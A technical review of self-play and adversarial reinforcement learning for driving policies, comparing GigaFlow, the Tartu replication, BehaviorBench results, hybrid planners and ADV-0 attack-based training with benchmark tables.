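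In CARLA, the car drives routes of one to three kilometres through simulated towns, with staged hazards such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded scenes and last 8 to 14 seconds. nuPlan's scenes come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and Waymax's from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo in several US cities. Once a scene starts, the surrounding vehicles are controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. In nuPlan the vehicles follow the centre of the lane, and in Waymax they follow the paths that human drivers took. Their starting positions and, in Waymax, their routes therefore come from human driving, but their reactions do not.

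The table compares GigaFlow with the best rival on each test. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | GigaFlow | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The competing methods were specialists, either designed by hand for one test or trained on its data. Like GigaFlow, the competing method on CARLA had exact knowledge of the traffic's positions. Waymax has no official overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues combined distance driven, collisions and departures from the road into one score. The original human trajectories score at most 99.1 on this measure, so it leaves almost no room for improvement.

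GigaFlow collided in 15 of nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios. Its developers reviewed each collision and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who could not react, and two to other vehicles running red lights. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They attributed 104 to the surrounding vehicles, which sometimes swerved into the car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision already under way. That left five that the policy caused and could have avoided.

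On CARLA, GigaFlow's developers attributed 33% of its infractions to gridlock caused by the simulator's traffic, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists darting out, and 16% to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights. Excusing the gridlock infractions is debatable, because coping with uncooperative traffic is part of driving. The rival policies would presumably also look better after a similar review, so the scores are good evidence that GigaFlow beats them but weaker evidence that it is nearly faultless.

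The paper reports an average of three million kilometres between incidents in a test where every driver was a copy of the same policy, set to drive cautiously on CARLA's roads. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the test shows only that the copies drive well with each other, which is what self-play trains them to do.

### The case for variety

A policy trained among drivers who all behave alike can come to depend on their habits. If every simulated driver stops at red lights, for example, nothing in training rewards checking the crossing traffic before moving off on green. GigaFlow varies the drivers, so the policy can't rely on such habits. An approaching vehicle may be a cautious lorry or a small car with almost no penalty for crashing, and the policy can judge how it will behave only from how it moves. A policy with that experience may treat a car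 driven by a formula as just another style of driver, and an unfamiliar junction as another arrangement of lanes and kerbs.

The results support this argument, as one policy beat specialists in three tests with different maps, traffic and criteria for good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, whereas nuPlan rewards progress and does not penalise running red lights. CARLA is a weak test of performance on unfamiliar maps, since GigaFlow trained on variants of CARLA's towns, but the maps in nuPlan and Waymax were new to it. nuPlan also includes left-hand traffic, although the mirrored training maps had probably prepared the policy for that. The policy showed no visible loss of nominal performance, unlike those in several of the walking and flying experiments. Reward conditioning may be the reason, because the policy does not need one compromise driving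 style for every setting.

However, comparing GigaFlow with its rivals cannot separate the effect of variety from that of scale. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that many of its difficult skills, such as merging three streams of traffic into one, became reliable only after 100 billion to a trillion steps. A small amount of varied self-play might transfer much less well.

The policy also needs exact positions, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a GigaFlow-style teacher with random reward weights, then a student that copied the teacher's driving from simple rendered images of boxes and lines. During this stage the student controlled every car in the scene. They then adapted only the student's vision network to real images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, the student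 scored 38.5, just above the 38.1 of the best rival trained on human trajectories. Self-play driving can therefore carry over to camera images, but on the hardest group of scenarios the student scored 21.6, while another version of that rival scored 32.5.

### Training on the streets of Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia published *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, about their attempt to build a similar system for their city. They used a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They placed 32 agents at a time in an area 200 metres square and randomised reward weights, vehicle sizes and traffic lights much as GigaFlow does. They trained two networks. Deep Sets resembles GigaFlow's network but has a memory, and the Transformer compares all the objects around the car with one another.

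| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The change of map is only one possible reason for the gap. The Tartu networks are about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's. Deep Sets trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500. GigaFlow began to master many of its harder skills at about 950 years of driving, which neither Tartu network reached.

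Reward conditioning worked in Tartu. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. If weights were drawn uniformly from that scale, only 19% of vehicle pairs would include such a vehicle. Agents also drove to the left or right of the lane centre depending on which offset they were rewarded for.

CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions, so a policy can score badly without crashing often. The Transformer completed 84% of the official test routes and hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GigaFlow. Its low score came largely from infractions at traffic lights and stop signs.

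### Faults in the reward

A policy that breaks a traffic rule in a test may have failed to generalise, or it may be doing what its training rewarded. More varied training could help if the policy failed to generalise, but if the training rewarded the violation, the reward needs to change.

The training in Tartu included no reward for stopping at stop signs, because the city's map does not distinguish them from the much more common give-way signs and the researchers did not want the car to stop at give-way signs without reason. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the proper place. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

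A test on the training map confirmed that unfamiliar roads were not the cause. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one of the 63 encounters, so the agents had learned to negotiate junctions without using the lines.

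At traffic lights, the training penalty applied when any part of the car touched a red stop line. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. This mismatch probably explains about 84% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. In the other 16%, the car avoided the training penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red.

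GigaFlow's near-perfect record at lights and signs is hard to explain, because its reward appears to be very similar. Its paper mentions a stop-sign penalty in one place, but the detailed definition covers only red lights. If GigaFlow used a stop-sign penalty that the definition omits, that could explain part of the difference. Sisask and colleagues have no explanation for the difference at red lights. Training on CARLA's own road layouts may have helped GigaFlow there, though nobody has tested this.

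### Failures of generalisation

Other failures do look like failures to generalise. In some of CARLA's tight turns, the Tartu policies stopped halfway although they had room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that these turns were out of distribution, since their policies, unlike GigaFlow's, had never trained on CARLA's maps.

The policies also relied too much on other drivers' cooperation. When one pulled out to overtake in CARLA and met an oncoming rule-based car, both braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. In self-play, the oncoming car would have been another copy of the policy, with its own incentive to clear the road. Randomising reward weights does not remove this problem, because even a reckless agent is rewarded for reaching its destination.

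A change in vehicle dynamics could be even more damaging. Early versions of the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little for its more complex vehicle physics. The researchers solved this by varying the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training, without including the values in the policy's input. GigaFlow also varies these strengths, but it does include them in the input.

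On Waymax, whose maps were new to both systems, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenarios and GigaFlow in 0.43%. The researchers reviewed 56 of their policies' failures there. In about a third, the car hit the edge of the road, either because it drove too close or because its rear swung out as it turned away. In a fifth, another vehicle had appeared directly in front of the car or inside it. The collisions with the road edge could reflect imprecise driving in general rather than an unfamiliar map. Measuring how often the same policy hits the road edge in Tartu would help to distinguish between these explanations.

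### Conventions that human drivers do not share

A policy trained by self-play may drive in ways that people do not expect, even if its reward is sound and it generalises well. If the reward is for reaching a destination without a crash, traffic that keeps left gets the same reward as traffic that keeps right. The policy can therefore learn any convention that works among its copies, whether or not human drivers follow it.

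Rules about lanes and direction, like those in GigaFlow's reward, cover the obvious cases, but things like pace and the distance to leave when merging are harder to specify. On Waymax, GigaFlow drove 7% further in total than the human drivers had in the same scenes. Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings in speed, spacing and position on the road. GigaFlow scored 0.62 on it, with speed among its weakest areas. The recordings themselves scored 0.72, and a policy that never moved scored 0.50.

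Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, addressed this by anchoring self-play to a model of human driving. They used an existing model, trained on Waymo's recordings, that gives a probability for each of 200 short movements a road user could make next. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is this reference model, an agent's reward becomes

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

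and training also subtracts the penalty

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

which grows as the policy's choices depart from human ones. Suppose that in some situation people brake 70% of the time, keep their speed 25% of the time and swerve 5% of the time. A policy that swerves 80% of the time and splits the rest equally has a divergence of 1.93. One that brakes 60% of the time, keeps its speed 30% and swerves 10% has a divergence of only 0.03. The agent can still do something unusual to avoid a crash if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

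On a version of the Sim Agents test, plain self-play scored 0.710, the anchored policy 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766, so anchoring closed a little over half of the gap. In each model's closest simulated attempt, the average distance from the path the human had taken was 12.7 metres for plain self-play, 4.1 metres for the anchored policy and 1.5 metres for the imitation model. However, the anchored policy collided and left the road less often than the imitation models, and ran about ten times faster.

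Almost all of the improvement came from the divergence penalty. In a separate comparison, realism was 0.70 with the task reward alone, 0.69 with the log-probability reward added, and 0.73 with the penalty added instead. The log-probability reward favours the single most common action, so it makes drivers too uniform. The anchored policy reached 0.732 even with a weak reference model that scored only 0.636.

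These figures do not show how much anchoring would improve GigaFlow. The plain self-play policy in this comparison trained for a billion steps, a thousandth of GigaFlow's total, and without GigaFlow's random driving styles. GigaFlow's 0.62 was also scored under the test's 2023 rules, so it is probably not comparable with the later scores. Reasonable driving can also score poorly on the test. Chang and colleagues describe a policy that drove straight on, safely and legally, but lost marks because the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

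Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how often a self-play policy crashes among replayed human drivers, and how little human data is needed to make crashes rarer. They criticise GigaFlow for needing nine individually tuned reward terms, and used only a one-point reward for reaching the goal and a one-point penalty for crashing or leaving the road. They then added a penalty for diverging from a simple policy trained to imitate recorded drivers. With 30 minutes of recordings, the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Three hours of data gave 0.6% and thirty hours 0.8%, so more data barely helped. The added penalty also reduced the share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 mph, the threshold for a serious crash, from 23% to 2%.

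However, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. Its overall success rate (reaching the goal without a collision or leaving the road) therefore hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. The anchored policies also took about 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scenario, while the plain ones took 3.8. Much of that extra time was intended, because the anchored policies left larger gaps and gave way at junctions, as the human drivers did.

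## Self-play driving policies among unfamiliar drivers

In two of GigaFlow's three tests, a single formula controlled all the other vehicles, so its high scores are limited evidence of how it would drive among other kinds of driver. BehaviorBench, a benchmark that Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues published in May 2026, tests the same policy in the same scenes with eight different kinds of traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, they tested a policy trained by self-play for 100 billion steps. It drove well among copies of itself but noticeably worse in most other traffic, and they concluded that it had overfitted to its training opponents.

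Their policy is simpler than GigaFlow's. Its reward covers only reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Every copy has the same reward, so training includes none of GigaFlow's random driving styles. 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second each amount to about 317 years of driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500.

### Scenes and scoring

BehaviorBench takes its scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, each about nine seconds long. It has two sets of 1,000 scenes, one drawn at random and one made up of the scenes with the highest interactivity scores. The score measures how much the recorded driver had to deal with other road users. The largest part, 30%, is the number of road users whose paths crossed the driver's. Another 20% is the time the driver spent less than three seconds from a collision. The rest covers braking and steering near others, the number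 of road users within 40 metres, and the distance to the destination. The score halves if the route needs no turn or lane change. It doesn't depend on how any planner performs, so the selection doesn't target one planner's weaknesses.

The benchmark then scores each simulated drive:

$$\text{score}=100\,G\,(1-C)\,(1-O)\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}}+0.3\,S_{\text{centring}}\big)$$

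$G$ is 1 if the car reaches its destination, $C$ is 1 if it causes a collision, and $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road. Otherwise each is 0. The three $S$ terms range from 0 to 1 and measure smoothness, alignment with the lane and closeness to its centre.

When driving among copies of itself, the self-play policy reached its destination in 96.9% of interactive scenes but scored only 59.53, because it drove roughly (its average smoothness was 0.25) and strayed from the lane centre. The benchmark gives a car that waits until time runs out a score of zero, the same as one that crashes.

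The tested car is always at fault if it hits a pedestrian or cyclist. It is also at fault if it hits a stationary car or a car ahead that it is closing in on. For contact from the side or behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. The scenes have no working traffic lights or stop signs.

### The other drivers

The most common kind of test traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which also controls the traffic in nuPlan and Waymax. It sets a car's acceleration to

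$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $a$ the maximum acceleration. In BehaviorBench, $a$ is 1 metre per second squared and $v_0$ is 15 metres per second. If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, the desired gap is 16 metres. With an actual gap of 20 metres, the car accelerates gently, at 0.16 metres per second squared. With a gap of 10 metres, it brakes at about 1.8. The formula has no term for a car that is waiting to merge or crossing from the side, so IDM drivers do not negotiate.

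The second kind of traffic consists of copies of the self-play policy. The third is SMART, an imitation model that learned from Waymo's recordings to predict each vehicle's next half-second of movement. In the fourth, every car replays its recorded path. Three more kinds use a single self-play network with reward conditioning to drive in aggressive, normal and cautious styles, and the last mixes those styles. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in all eight.

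Distelzweig and colleagues also used Waymo's realism test to measure how closely each kind of reactive traffic resembles human driving. On the interactive scenes, the recorded human driving scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, IDM 0.67 and the self-play policy 0.64. SMART is therefore the best available reactive substitute for human drivers.

### A rule-based planner for comparison

A policy's score can fall in unfamiliar traffic because the policy overfitted to the traffic it trained in, or because the new traffic is harder for any planner. Testing a planner that never trained against any of the traffic helps to tell these apart. The Predictive Driver Model (PDM) from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) is one such planner. It won the 2023 nuPlan competition using hand-written rules.

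PDM predicts that the surrounding vehicles will keep their current speed and direction for four seconds. It then simulates 15 IDM-style drives with different target speeds, scores each on rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the best. It cannot change lanes, so it often gets stuck in the interactive scenes.

The table shows both planners' results in the interactive scenes.

| Traffic | Self-play score | PDM score | Self-play at-fault collisions | PDM at-fault collisions |
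|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play copies | 59.53 | 29.06 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.44 | 33.98 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Normal | 54.05 | 29.55 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Mixture of styles | 51.46 | 24.55 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 48.50 | 30.43 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 46.69 | 23.99 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 16.54 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Replayed humans | 38.81 | 20.60 | 21.2% | 3.1% |

When IDM drivers replace the self-play copies, the self-play policy loses 22% of its score and PDM loses 17%. PDM cannot have overfitted to self-play cars, so its loss suggests that much of the self-play policy's loss also comes from harder traffic. Even a planner that uses IDM to drive scores 27% lower in IDM traffic than among self-play cars. One possible reason is that self-play cars drive quickly to their destinations and then disappear from the simulation, which clears the road for the remaining cars.

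At-fault collisions also explain little of the lower score with IDM. The self-play policy reached its destination in 80.2% of those scenes, 16.7 percentage points less than when it drove among copies of itself, while its at-fault collision rate rose by 3.5 points. In most of the other failures, it ran out of time or another vehicle hit it. In cautious traffic, PDM's score fell by 43% and the self-play policy's by 26%. A falling score alone is therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

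### Evidence from collisions

At-fault collisions support the conclusion better. The self-play policy's at-fault collision rate rose from 0.5% among self-play cars to 4.6% among SMART drivers and 5.9% in cautious traffic, while PDM's stayed at about 1%. PDM also scored slightly higher among SMART drivers than among self-play cars, so SMART traffic was not harder for it.

PDM's collision rates are low partly because it gets stuck, and a car that hardly moves has few chances to hit anything. In IDM traffic, PDM caused 6.9 collisions for every 100 destinations it reached, and the self-play policy caused 5.0. Among self-play cars, PDM caused 2.9 and the self-play policy caused 0.5. By this measure, the self-play policy was no more dangerous than PDM in IDM traffic, but its rate there was about ten times its rate among self-play cars, while PDM's was a little more than double.

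In the random scenes, the difference mostly disappears with IDM traffic: the self-play policy caused collisions in 1.4% of scenes and PDM in 1.2%, up from 0.3% and 0.2% among self-play cars. The evidence for overfitting to IDM-free traffic therefore comes mainly from scenes with a lot of interaction. With replayed traffic, however, the self-play policy caused more than twice as many collisions as PDM in the random scenes.

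Distelzweig and colleagues also tracked collisions in the interactive scenes during training. Among self-play cars, the policy's at-fault collision rate was near zero at every checkpoint tested, up to 100 billion steps. In IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily. The gap was even wider for a second policy, whose more detailed reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

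These curves are stronger evidence than the falling scores because harder traffic alone does not explain the lack of progress. If driving among copies of itself taught the policy general skills for avoiding collisions, more practice should have reduced its collisions with IDM drivers too. This probably did not happen because the policy almost never crashed in training, so further training gave it few crashes to learn from. However, the curves end at 100 billion steps, about when GigaFlow began to master many of its harder skills. Distelzweig and colleagues also did not repeat the training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

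"Overfitting" may be slightly the wrong word. Strictly, it would mean that training made the policy worse with other drivers, and the reported results do not include a steady rise in IDM collisions. A more cautious conclusion is that self-play stopped teaching the policy anything useful about IDM drivers.

An experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues shows that policies trained without self-play can also overspecialise in the drivers they train with. They trained some policies among replayed human drivers instead of copies of the policy. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of themselves controlled the other cars.

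### Replayed cars cannot react

The 21.2% collision rate with replayed humans may overstate how often the policy would hit real drivers, because a human driver would usually brake for a car in the way and a replayed one cannot. Such collisions are especially likely if the self-play policy drives faster than the recorded driver did, because it then reaches places where the other drivers never had to allow for a car.

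The fault rule excludes most cases where a replayed car hits the tested car from behind, but not every unfair collision. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that they are almost physically impossible to avoid. PDM's lower collision rate doesn't show how many of the collisions were avoidable, because PDM often didn't reach the point of conflict.

Other self-play policies have done much better with replayed traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues tested one with a similarly simple reward in 200 highly interactive scenes, running each scene ten times. It caused collisions in 4.9% of runs with replayed humans and 3.8% with IDM drivers, compared with 21.2% and 4.0% in BehaviorBench. The two tests used different scenes, vehicle physics and fault rules, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but the lower rate with replayed humans suggests that 21.2% is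 not typical of self-play.

The results also suggest that training on varied roads and starting positions helps a policy cope with unfamiliar drivers. The table shows at-fault collisions in the same 200 scenes for policies trained by self-play on different numbers of recorded scenes.

| Training scenes | With IDM drivers | With replayed humans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
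| 1,000 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 4.9% |

The other drivers in training were always copies of the policy, so most of this improvement came without any new kind of opponent. The improvement stopped at about 10,000 scenes.

Self-play training seems to need only a rough estimate of real traffic density. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore by self-play in generated traffic. Moderate errors in the assumed traffic density made almost no difference, but large ones clearly lowered the success rate.

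### Self-play with varied driving styles

Distelzweig and colleagues accept that GigaFlow's reward conditioning can narrow the gap, but their main table doesn't include a planner trained that way. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a planner on the same scenes, also after 100 billion steps of self-play. In its normal style, the planner scored 60.64 among normal-style cars controlled by the same network, 48.95 with IDM and 55.68 with replayed humans.

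This policy lost 19% of its score when IDM drivers replaced normal-style cars, as did PDM in BehaviorBench. With replayed humans, this policy lost only 8%, while PDM lost 30%. There is no sign in these scores that it had overfitted to drivers like itself. Its reward was also more detailed than the simple policy's, but the varied driving styles are more likely to explain the difference. The extra detail alone probably does not, because the policy with a detailed but fixed reward had the wider collision gap.

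Wei and colleagues' policy failed mostly by waiting too long. In the interactive scenes, it ran out of time in 23.1% of drives and caused a collision in 3.8%, averaged over all eight kinds of traffic. The simple self-play policy caused collisions in about 5.5% of drives but reached its destination in 84%, compared with 68% for Wei and colleagues' policy. When Wei and colleagues switched their policy to its aggressive style, without retraining, its average score rose from 58.53 to 69.85 and its at-fault collisions rose from 3.75% to 4.38%. The benchmark's score treats a late arrival and a crash as equally bad, so the aggressive style may not be an improvement for someone who would accept many late arrivals to prevent one crash.

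Sisask and colleagues also varied driving styles by training their Tartu policies with random reward weights, but those policies still relied too much on other drivers' cooperation. Another option is to include other kinds of driver in training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained only among IDM-controlled and replayed cars with one that also met up to ten copies of itself. Adding the copies gave no consistent advantage. Average results over six closed-loop tests were similar, although the self-play version trained for twice as many updates.

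### Routine and unusual scenes in nuPlan

Distelzweig and colleagues also ran their planners on two established tests, after training the self-play policy on nuPlan's maps. Val14 has 1,118 nuPlan scenes, most of them routine. InterPlan, from *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), has 80 scenes built by hand around rarer events, such as accidents, construction sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. Both tests use forms of IDM traffic.

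| Test | Self-play | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, overall | 67.24 | 92.13 |
| Val14, comfort | 39.18 | 94.72 |
| Val14, time to collision | 62.52 | 93.83 |
| Val14, progress along route | 92.26 | 90.26 |
| interPlan, overall | 42.10 | 41.68 |
| interPlan, comfort | 11.25 | 93.75 |
| interPlan, driving direction | 61.25 | 100 |
| interPlan, progress along route | 69.62 | 44.91 |

On Val14, the self-play policy made slightly more progress than PDM, but its driving was rough and left small safety margins. Its reward did not include comfort or safe distances, so unfamiliar drivers are probably not the main reason for its low score. Other learned planners have scored far higher. *CaRL* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning in nuPlan itself, scored 90.6 with IDM traffic, and GigaFlow scored slightly higher on a nuPlan test of the same size.

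The two planners are effectively tied on interPlan, since a difference of 0.42 points over 80 scenes is equivalent to about a third of one scene. PDM drove smoothly and legally but got less than half as far as it should have, while the self-play policy got further but often drove in the wrong direction. Both scored well below the best result, 74, from *RAD-LAD* (2026), which combines rules with a learned planner and can change lanes.

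PDM's lead on Val14 may also depend on the traffic model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warned that IDM traffic could unfairly favour planners that make the same assumptions. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM drivers with a learned traffic model, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher.

In BehaviorBench, the rule-based planner PDM also scored higher in routine driving with IDM drivers (63.67) than with SMART drivers (60.86), but it did better with SMART in the interactive scenes. IDM traffic therefore seems to favour rule-based planners mainly where following the lane is enough.

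### Combining PDM with the self-play policy

PDM is safe but gets stuck, while the self-play policy makes progress but takes more risks. Distelzweig and colleagues combined them in a hybrid planner. At each step, PDM scores its 15 possible drives, and the car follows the best one if it scores above zero. If all score zero, because each would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over.

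The hybrid planner simulates the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second, assuming that the other vehicles keep their current speed and direction, and picks the action with the best outcome. Longer simulations made the results worse in interactive scenes, probably because that assumption ignores other drivers' reactions and makes the planner too cautious.

| Traffic, interactive scenes | Self-play score | Hybrid score | Self-play at-fault | Hybrid at-fault | Self-play arrivals | Hybrid arrivals |
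|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play copies | 59.53 | 59.37 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 84.9% |
| SMART | 48.50 | 54.09 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
| IDM | 46.69 | 48.49 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 80.2% | 66.7% |
| Cautious | 44.34 | 47.60 | 5.9% | 1.7% | 76.0% | 67.2% |
| Replayed humans | 38.81 | 41.66 | 21.2% | 14.6% | 63.7% | 57.3% |

The hybrid planner caused fewer collisions in all the unfamiliar traffic shown here. It scored higher despite reaching fewer destinations, because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane better. In nominal conditions, if those mean traffic made up of its own copies, its score fell slightly, but its arrivals fell sharply, by 12 points. In the random scenes, it had the best score in every kind of traffic. With IDM drivers, for example, it scored 65.82, compared with 63.67 for PDM and 58.77 for the self-play policy.

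Part of the hybrid planner's lead may come from how it selects actions. When the self-play policy takes over, the planner ranks simulated outcomes with the benchmark's scoring formula, an advantage that neither PDM nor the self-play policy had. NuPlan was too slow for these extra simulations, so there the hybrid planner used the self-play policy's most likely action directly. It scored 92.49 on Val14 and 43.24 on interPlan, 0.36 and 1.56 points above PDM. The switching rule alone therefore added little to the overall scores on those tests, although it raised the no-collision score on interPlan from PDM's 91.25 to 97.50.

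### Why cautious driving caused more collisions than normal driving

Distelzweig and colleagues also let the reward-conditioned network drive the tested car through the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, using each of its three styles. The aggressive style had the most collisions, as expected, but the cautious style had slightly more than the normal one. They suggest that a hesitant car creates danger in dense traffic. For example, a car that starts to cross a junction and then stops halfway blocks the road for longer than one that keeps going.

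The reward settings may be another explanation. The cautious and normal styles have the same collision penalty, but the cautious style has twice the penalty for harsh braking or steering. A cautious driver loses at least 1 point for a second of hard braking and 4 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, so it may brake too gently in an emergency. It also has to arrive at its destination at under 5 metres per second, and its reward favours driving half a metre away from the lane centre.

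The difference between the two styles was small, but a second test supports the same conclusion. When every car in a scene drove in the same style, cautious cars matched the human collision record less closely than cars of any other style, even the aggressive ones, in both sets of scenes.

Wei and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction when they trained their policy to imitate its own cautious style. Its at-fault collision rate across all eight kinds of traffic fell to 1.86%, compared with 2.17% after the same amount of ordinary self-play. These results are compatible if hesitation mostly causes other drivers to hit the cautious car, because an at-fault rate excludes most of those collisions.

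## Driving policies trained with perturbed or adversarial traffic

Once a self-play policy rarely crashes in training, making the traffic deliberately dangerous can give it more to learn from. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does this with a method called ADV-0, which trains the driving policy alongside a second model, the attacker. The attacker chooses a nearby vehicle's path to lower the driving policy's return.

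### How ADV-0 generates an attack

ADV-0 uses 500 interactive nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo and rebuilt in the MetaDrive simulator. The attacker starts out as a traffic model trained on human driving, which generates 32 possible paths for another vehicle in the scene. ADV-0 estimates the driving policy's return against each path. The policy gains reward for progress and for arriving, and loses 10 points for a crash or for leaving the road. Simulating all 32 drives would be slow, so ADV-0 compares each path with the policy's last five drives in the same scene and calculates whether the two vehicles would have overlapped and how far the policy's car would have got.

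If $\hat J_k$ is the estimated return against path $k$, ADV-0 picks that path with probability

$$P(Y_k)=\frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ in ADV-0 controls how strongly it favours paths that leave the policy with low returns. If three paths would give returns of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, ADV-0 picks them about 4%, 11% and 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. At 5, it picks each about a third of the time, which is close to domain randomisation. Near zero, it always picks the path with the lowest return. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best driving policies. This value presumably applies to rescaled returns, because raw returns often differ by several points and 0.1 would then almost always select the worst path.

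RAPO used the same exponential weighting on single steps, while ADV-0 applies it to whole paths. In the ideal version, the weight multiplies the path's probability under the original traffic model, so a path with zero probability stays at zero, however much damage it would do.

The quick estimates are fairly accurate. In a check with 12,800 full simulations, they identified the most damaging path 61% of the time. The policy's average return was 29.9 under the chosen attacks, compared with 27.6 under the most damaging paths and 43.2 under random ones. But ADV-0 fixes the path before the drive begins, so the attacking vehicle can't respond to what the car does.

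### Updating both sides

As the policy improves, fewer of the 32 proposed paths are difficult for it. ADV-0 therefore retrains the traffic model at intervals, using a technique from language-model training. For pairs of paths from the same scene, it raises the probability of the more damaging path relative to the other. It uses a pair only if the estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and the paths are more than 2 metres apart, so that small estimation errors don't determine which path is ranked as more damaging. The training objective also penalises KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model.

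The driving policy then trains against the fixed attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats. Each new drive replaces an old one in the record of five drives, so the next attacks target the policy's current weaknesses.

Adversarial training works better when the attacker is updated as the policy learns. With TD3, one of six learning algorithms in the study, the policy crashed in 25.5% of tests after training with the full method, 34.4% with ordinary replayed traffic, and 37.8% with an attacker trained once against the initial policy and then frozen.

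### Crashes in ordinary and hostile traffic

The table shows crash rates for policies trained in four kinds of traffic and tested in five, averaged over the six algorithms with five runs each. CAT is an earlier adversarial method that selects paths by their probability of causing a collision, and SAGE is another attack generator.

| Test traffic | Trained on replays | Trained on hand-designed attacks | Trained on CAT | Trained on ADV-0 |
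|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed humans | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| Hand-designed attacks | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 28.9% |

The ADV-0 policies had the fewest crashes in every kind of traffic, including three kinds of attack that they had not trained against. They handled the hand-designed attacks better than policies trained on those attacks. CAT and ADV-0 both select their attacks from a traffic model's proposals, so the hand-designed attacks are probably the stricter test of transfer.

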